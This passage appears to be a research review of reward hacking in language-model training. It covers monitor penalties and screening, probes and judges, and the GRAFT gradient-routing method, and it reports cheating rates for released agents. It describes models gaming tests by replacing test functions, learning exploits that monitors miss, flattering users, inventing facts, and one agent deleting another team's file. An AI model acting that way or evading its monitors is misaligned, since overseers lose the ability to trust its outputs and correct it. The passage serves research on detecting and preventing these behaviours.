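Without the penalty, the easily detected exploit yields the most reward on every task. The penalty removes nearly all of that reward, and honest work then yields the most on tasks the policy is very likely to solve. But if more than a quarter of similar tasks are unsolvable, the exploit that the monitor often misses yields more than honest work. Penalties can therefore favour undetected exploits, and the developer may see only that the monitor raises fewer alarms.

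On tasks that are certainly unsolvable, honest work earns no reward, so the penalty removes the incentive to exploit only if d₂ exceeds 1 − c − k, which is 0.9 here. The developer could also add a fine on top of the lost reward, but in this example the fine would have to be more than twice the full reward, even if the monitor never flagged honest work by mistake. Choosing the right fine requires knowing d₂, which the developer can't work out from the monitor's alarms alone.

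Hochberg considers two alternatives. Fixing the flaw removes the reward for both exploits, as the table shows, though developers can fix only the flaws they know about. They can also reward the policy for reporting that a task is impossible. To discourage false reports, they check a share s of the reports and pay nothing for those that prove false. With a reward of r for an accepted report, reporting pays

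r[1 − s(1 − w)].

With r = 0.8 and s = 1/3, the average reward for reporting is 0.67 when half of similar tasks are unsolvable, compared with 0.60 for the exploit, which is often missed. When all the tasks are solvable, reporting gets 0.53 and honest work gets 0.80. If the developer checks too many reports, the exploit becomes the best choice again on some tasks that may or may not be solvable. If the developer checks too few, the policy reports tasks it could have solved. According to Hochberg, OpenAI's graders now reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks. OpenAI also leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag an output, to avoid training models to hide misaligned behaviour.

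A second monitor that is not used in training can help show whether a penalty has worked. Suppose 10% of outputs contain an exploit that the training monitor detects 30% of the time and the second monitor detects 80% of the time. If the monitors otherwise perform equally well, the share of outputs flagged by the second monitor will be 5 percentage points higher. If both flag about the same share, the exploit may be gone, or both monitors may be missing it.

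These results follow from assumed costs and detection rates, which nobody has measured for real language models. Hochberg's reanalysis of 266 published training runs also gives some evidence for penalties. The runs rewarded code for passing a visible test, with penalties of varying strength for outputs that a deception detector flagged. The gap between how often the policy's code passed the visible test and how often it passed all the tests exceeded 30 percentage points in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 with the strongest one. A low detector score was still poor evidence of good behaviour, since 75 of the 119 runs with low scores had a gap of more than 10 points.

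### Comparing interventions on one loophole

A benchmark from December 2025 tested penalties alongside other interventions on a single exploit. Qwen3-4B was trained to solve programming problems, but a flaw in the environment let its code replace the function meant to test it. Without an intervention, the model learned the exploit within about 100 training steps in every run. Each intervention was tested in three runs.

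The benchmark included three kinds of monitor: one that had the true labels, a language-model judge, and a probe (a small classifier run on the policy's internal activations). When a monitor flagged an output, the researchers either subtracted a penalty or discarded the output from training, which they called screening. They also tried inoculation prompting, which encourages the exploit in the prompt during training and removes that encouragement afterwards.

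| Intervention | Monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Exploit in 79% of test answers |
| Penalty | Always correct | About 0% |
| Screening | Always correct | 0.9% |
| Penalty | 90% accurate, with random errors | 15% on average; one run learned the exploit |
| Penalty | Probe | 0% |
| Screening | Probe | One run learned the exploit |
| Inoculation prompting | None | Modest protection that varied between runs |

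Screening was less effective than a penalty even when the monitor made no mistakes. The policy sometimes replaced the test function while also solving the problem correctly, and those outputs stayed in training and sustained the behavior. When the monitor was less accurate, however, penalties reduced coding ability more than screening did, because they also punished correct answers.

The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, yet it prevented the exploit better than the monitor that was 90% accurate. Each intervention was run three times, so this could partly be luck. The judge's accuracy in recognising exploits fell to about 50% during training.

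In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested the same model and loophole again, with ten runs per setting. This time, the model learned the exploit in most runs despite a penalty from a probe or a judge. The earlier benchmark had trained its probe on answers to the same kind of programming problem, whereas the new probe was trained on other data. A probe trained on exploits from their own runs worked much better, but developers would first need examples of the exploit they want to prevent.

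The rewards help to explain why the kind of error matters. In this environment, code earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and the penalty was also 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, an exploit earns an average of

0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time, and that the monitor wrongly flags 10% of the time, earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

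Honest work therefore earns more reward as long as the monitor's errors are random, because the policy can't learn to benefit from them. A real monitor makes systematic errors. If the policy found a form of the exploit that the monitor detected only half the time, the exploit would earn 2.0 on average. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that simulated monitors with random errors did at least as well as real monitors, even when the simulated ones were less accurate.

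By the same arithmetic, honest work that succeeded 15% of the time would earn only 0.65, less than the exploit earns with the 90% accurate monitor. Easier problems should therefore make runs less likely to learn the exploit, and in runs without a monitor they did. All the runs on the hardest set of problems learned it, compared with 60% on the easiest.

Stronger penalties suppressed the exploit more often but also put more pressure on the policy to evade the monitor. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, although all the judges had performed about equally well beforehand. Using several judges gave limited protection. When training against one judge cut its accuracy by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training also fell, by 30% to 34%.

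Wong and colleagues then combined their best settings on two other tasks. In medical chat, both probes and judges reduced sycophancy to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. In biography writing, the best judge stopped the policy from inventing facts to earn more reward for detail, but the best probe reduced the invention only slightly.

Penalties do not always lead to evasion. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), lowering the reward for outputs flagged by two kinds of probe kept exploitation low in all three runs, and the probes still detected nearly all of a fixed set of exploits afterwards. Building the probe directly into the training loss was less reliable, and by the end of training the probe no longer flagged any of those exploits.

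### Confining what exploits teach

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a way to use a monitor without changing the reward. The method, GRAFT, keeps a pretrained model's original parameters fixed and adds two new sets. The "retain" set is for the intended skills. The "forget" set is for the exploits, and developers remove it after training.

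Suppose U is the training update from outputs that the monitor does not flag, F the update from outputs that it does flag, and A the update from a separate set of tasks that have no loophole. The two sets of parameters receive

retain: U + A

forget: U + 2F.

Flagged exploits keep their full reward, so the policy gains nothing by evading the monitor. Training on these exploits updates only the forget parameters. The policy trains on the separate tasks with those parameters switched off, so that it learns to work without them.

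The largest reinforcement learning test used Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles with three known kinds of exploit. The monitor detected every instance of one kind and none of the others. With a penalty, the policy stopped using the detected exploit but used another in about 26% of its outputs. With GRAFT, it used the detected exploit in up to 38% of outputs during training. Once the researchers removed the forget parameters, exploits of all kinds fell to nearly zero. When no exploit was possible, the policy's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

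The monitor's decisions were essential. When Ward and colleagues trained both sets of parameters on every output and then removed one set, the policy still used exploits about 22% of the time.

A toy example shows how GRAFT differs from a penalty. A 135-million-parameter model answered questions such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earned 1 point, but a flaw in the reward added 0.1 for each use of words such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor detected "actually" but not "indeed". With a penalty, the policy learned to use "indeed" all the time, an example of moving to the nearest unblocked strategy. GRAFT gave the policy no incentive to favour one word over the other. Removing the forget parameters reduced both kinds of exploit in this task and in five similar ones.

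Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why GRAFT can remove exploits that the monitor never detected. First, a policy that already earns full reward from a detected exploit gains little by learning another. Second, the forget parameters may make undetected exploits so likely during training that they cause only small updates to the retain parameters. Third, the forget parameters may already contain features useful for exploits in general, so more of the learning happens there. The first reason fits the arithmetic puzzles, where the other exploits never became common. The evidence for the other two is weak.

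The first reason cannot explain the results of another experiment, in which Qwen3-32B imitated a fixed set of recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained exploits, but the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the GRAFT model to find exploits, it used none on 99 test tasks, while a model trained only on honest sessions used them about 30% of the time. Without the prompt, most methods had low exploit rates and GRAFT's advantage was much less clear. Each method had only one training run.

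Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that they tested only small models and simple monitors. None of the monitors in their reinforcement learning tests was a language model. They also deliberately chose tasks on which penalties fail, so the results do not show how often developers would need GRAFT.

The method also has drawbacks. Outputs without a flag train both sets of parameters, so removing the forget parameters can remove useful skills, and GRAFT often did worse than penalties on the intended task. If nearly every output becomes an exploit, the policy has almost no good outputs to learn from. In two of the toy tasks, performance fell almost to zero when the researchers left out the training with the forget parameters switched off. If undetected exploits have little in common with detected ones, the policy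 may learn them in the retain parameters, and removing the forget parameters won't remove them.

GRAFT still needs a monitor that recognises some exploits. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tests whether preparing one set of parameters in advance to attract exploits can replace labels from training. This suppressed about 63% of exploits, a smaller share than the methods with labelled examples suppressed.

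### How readily models learn exploits

The experiments above used tasks in which policies reliably learned exploits, but EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that exploits can be hard to produce. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole and trained Qwen3 models on them, mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. Across many variations of reinforcement learning, the models learned exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for some. Many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that weak tests had missed.

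The much smaller Qwen3-4B learned its exploit in every run of the December 2025 benchmark, so size alone does not explain the difference. That benchmark used the same loophole in every problem, and a policy that found it once could use it everywhere. EleutherAI's problems had many different loopholes, so a policy had to learn something more general, though the two projects also differed in other ways.

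Models also differ in how readily they use exploits without being asked. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on another 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%. An intervention tested only on Qwen3 might therefore look more effective than it would be on a model that generalises exploits more readily.

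Large differences also appear among released models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker runs each model through 25 scenarios and averages the cheating rates. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent assigned to free storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

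| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates do not show which training method prevents cheating. The models differ in size, training data, tasks, rewards and safety training, and the tracker tests only the finished products. The rates for Google's two models differ nearly eightfold, so even a comparison within one company mixes several possible causes. Small differences between low rates also mean little, because a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%.

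The rates also depend on the choice of scenarios and on which kinds of cheating the test can detect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports finding cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. To attribute a difference in rates to a training method, researchers would have to train copies of the same model on the same tasks, changing only that method, and then test all of them for exploits that played no part in training.
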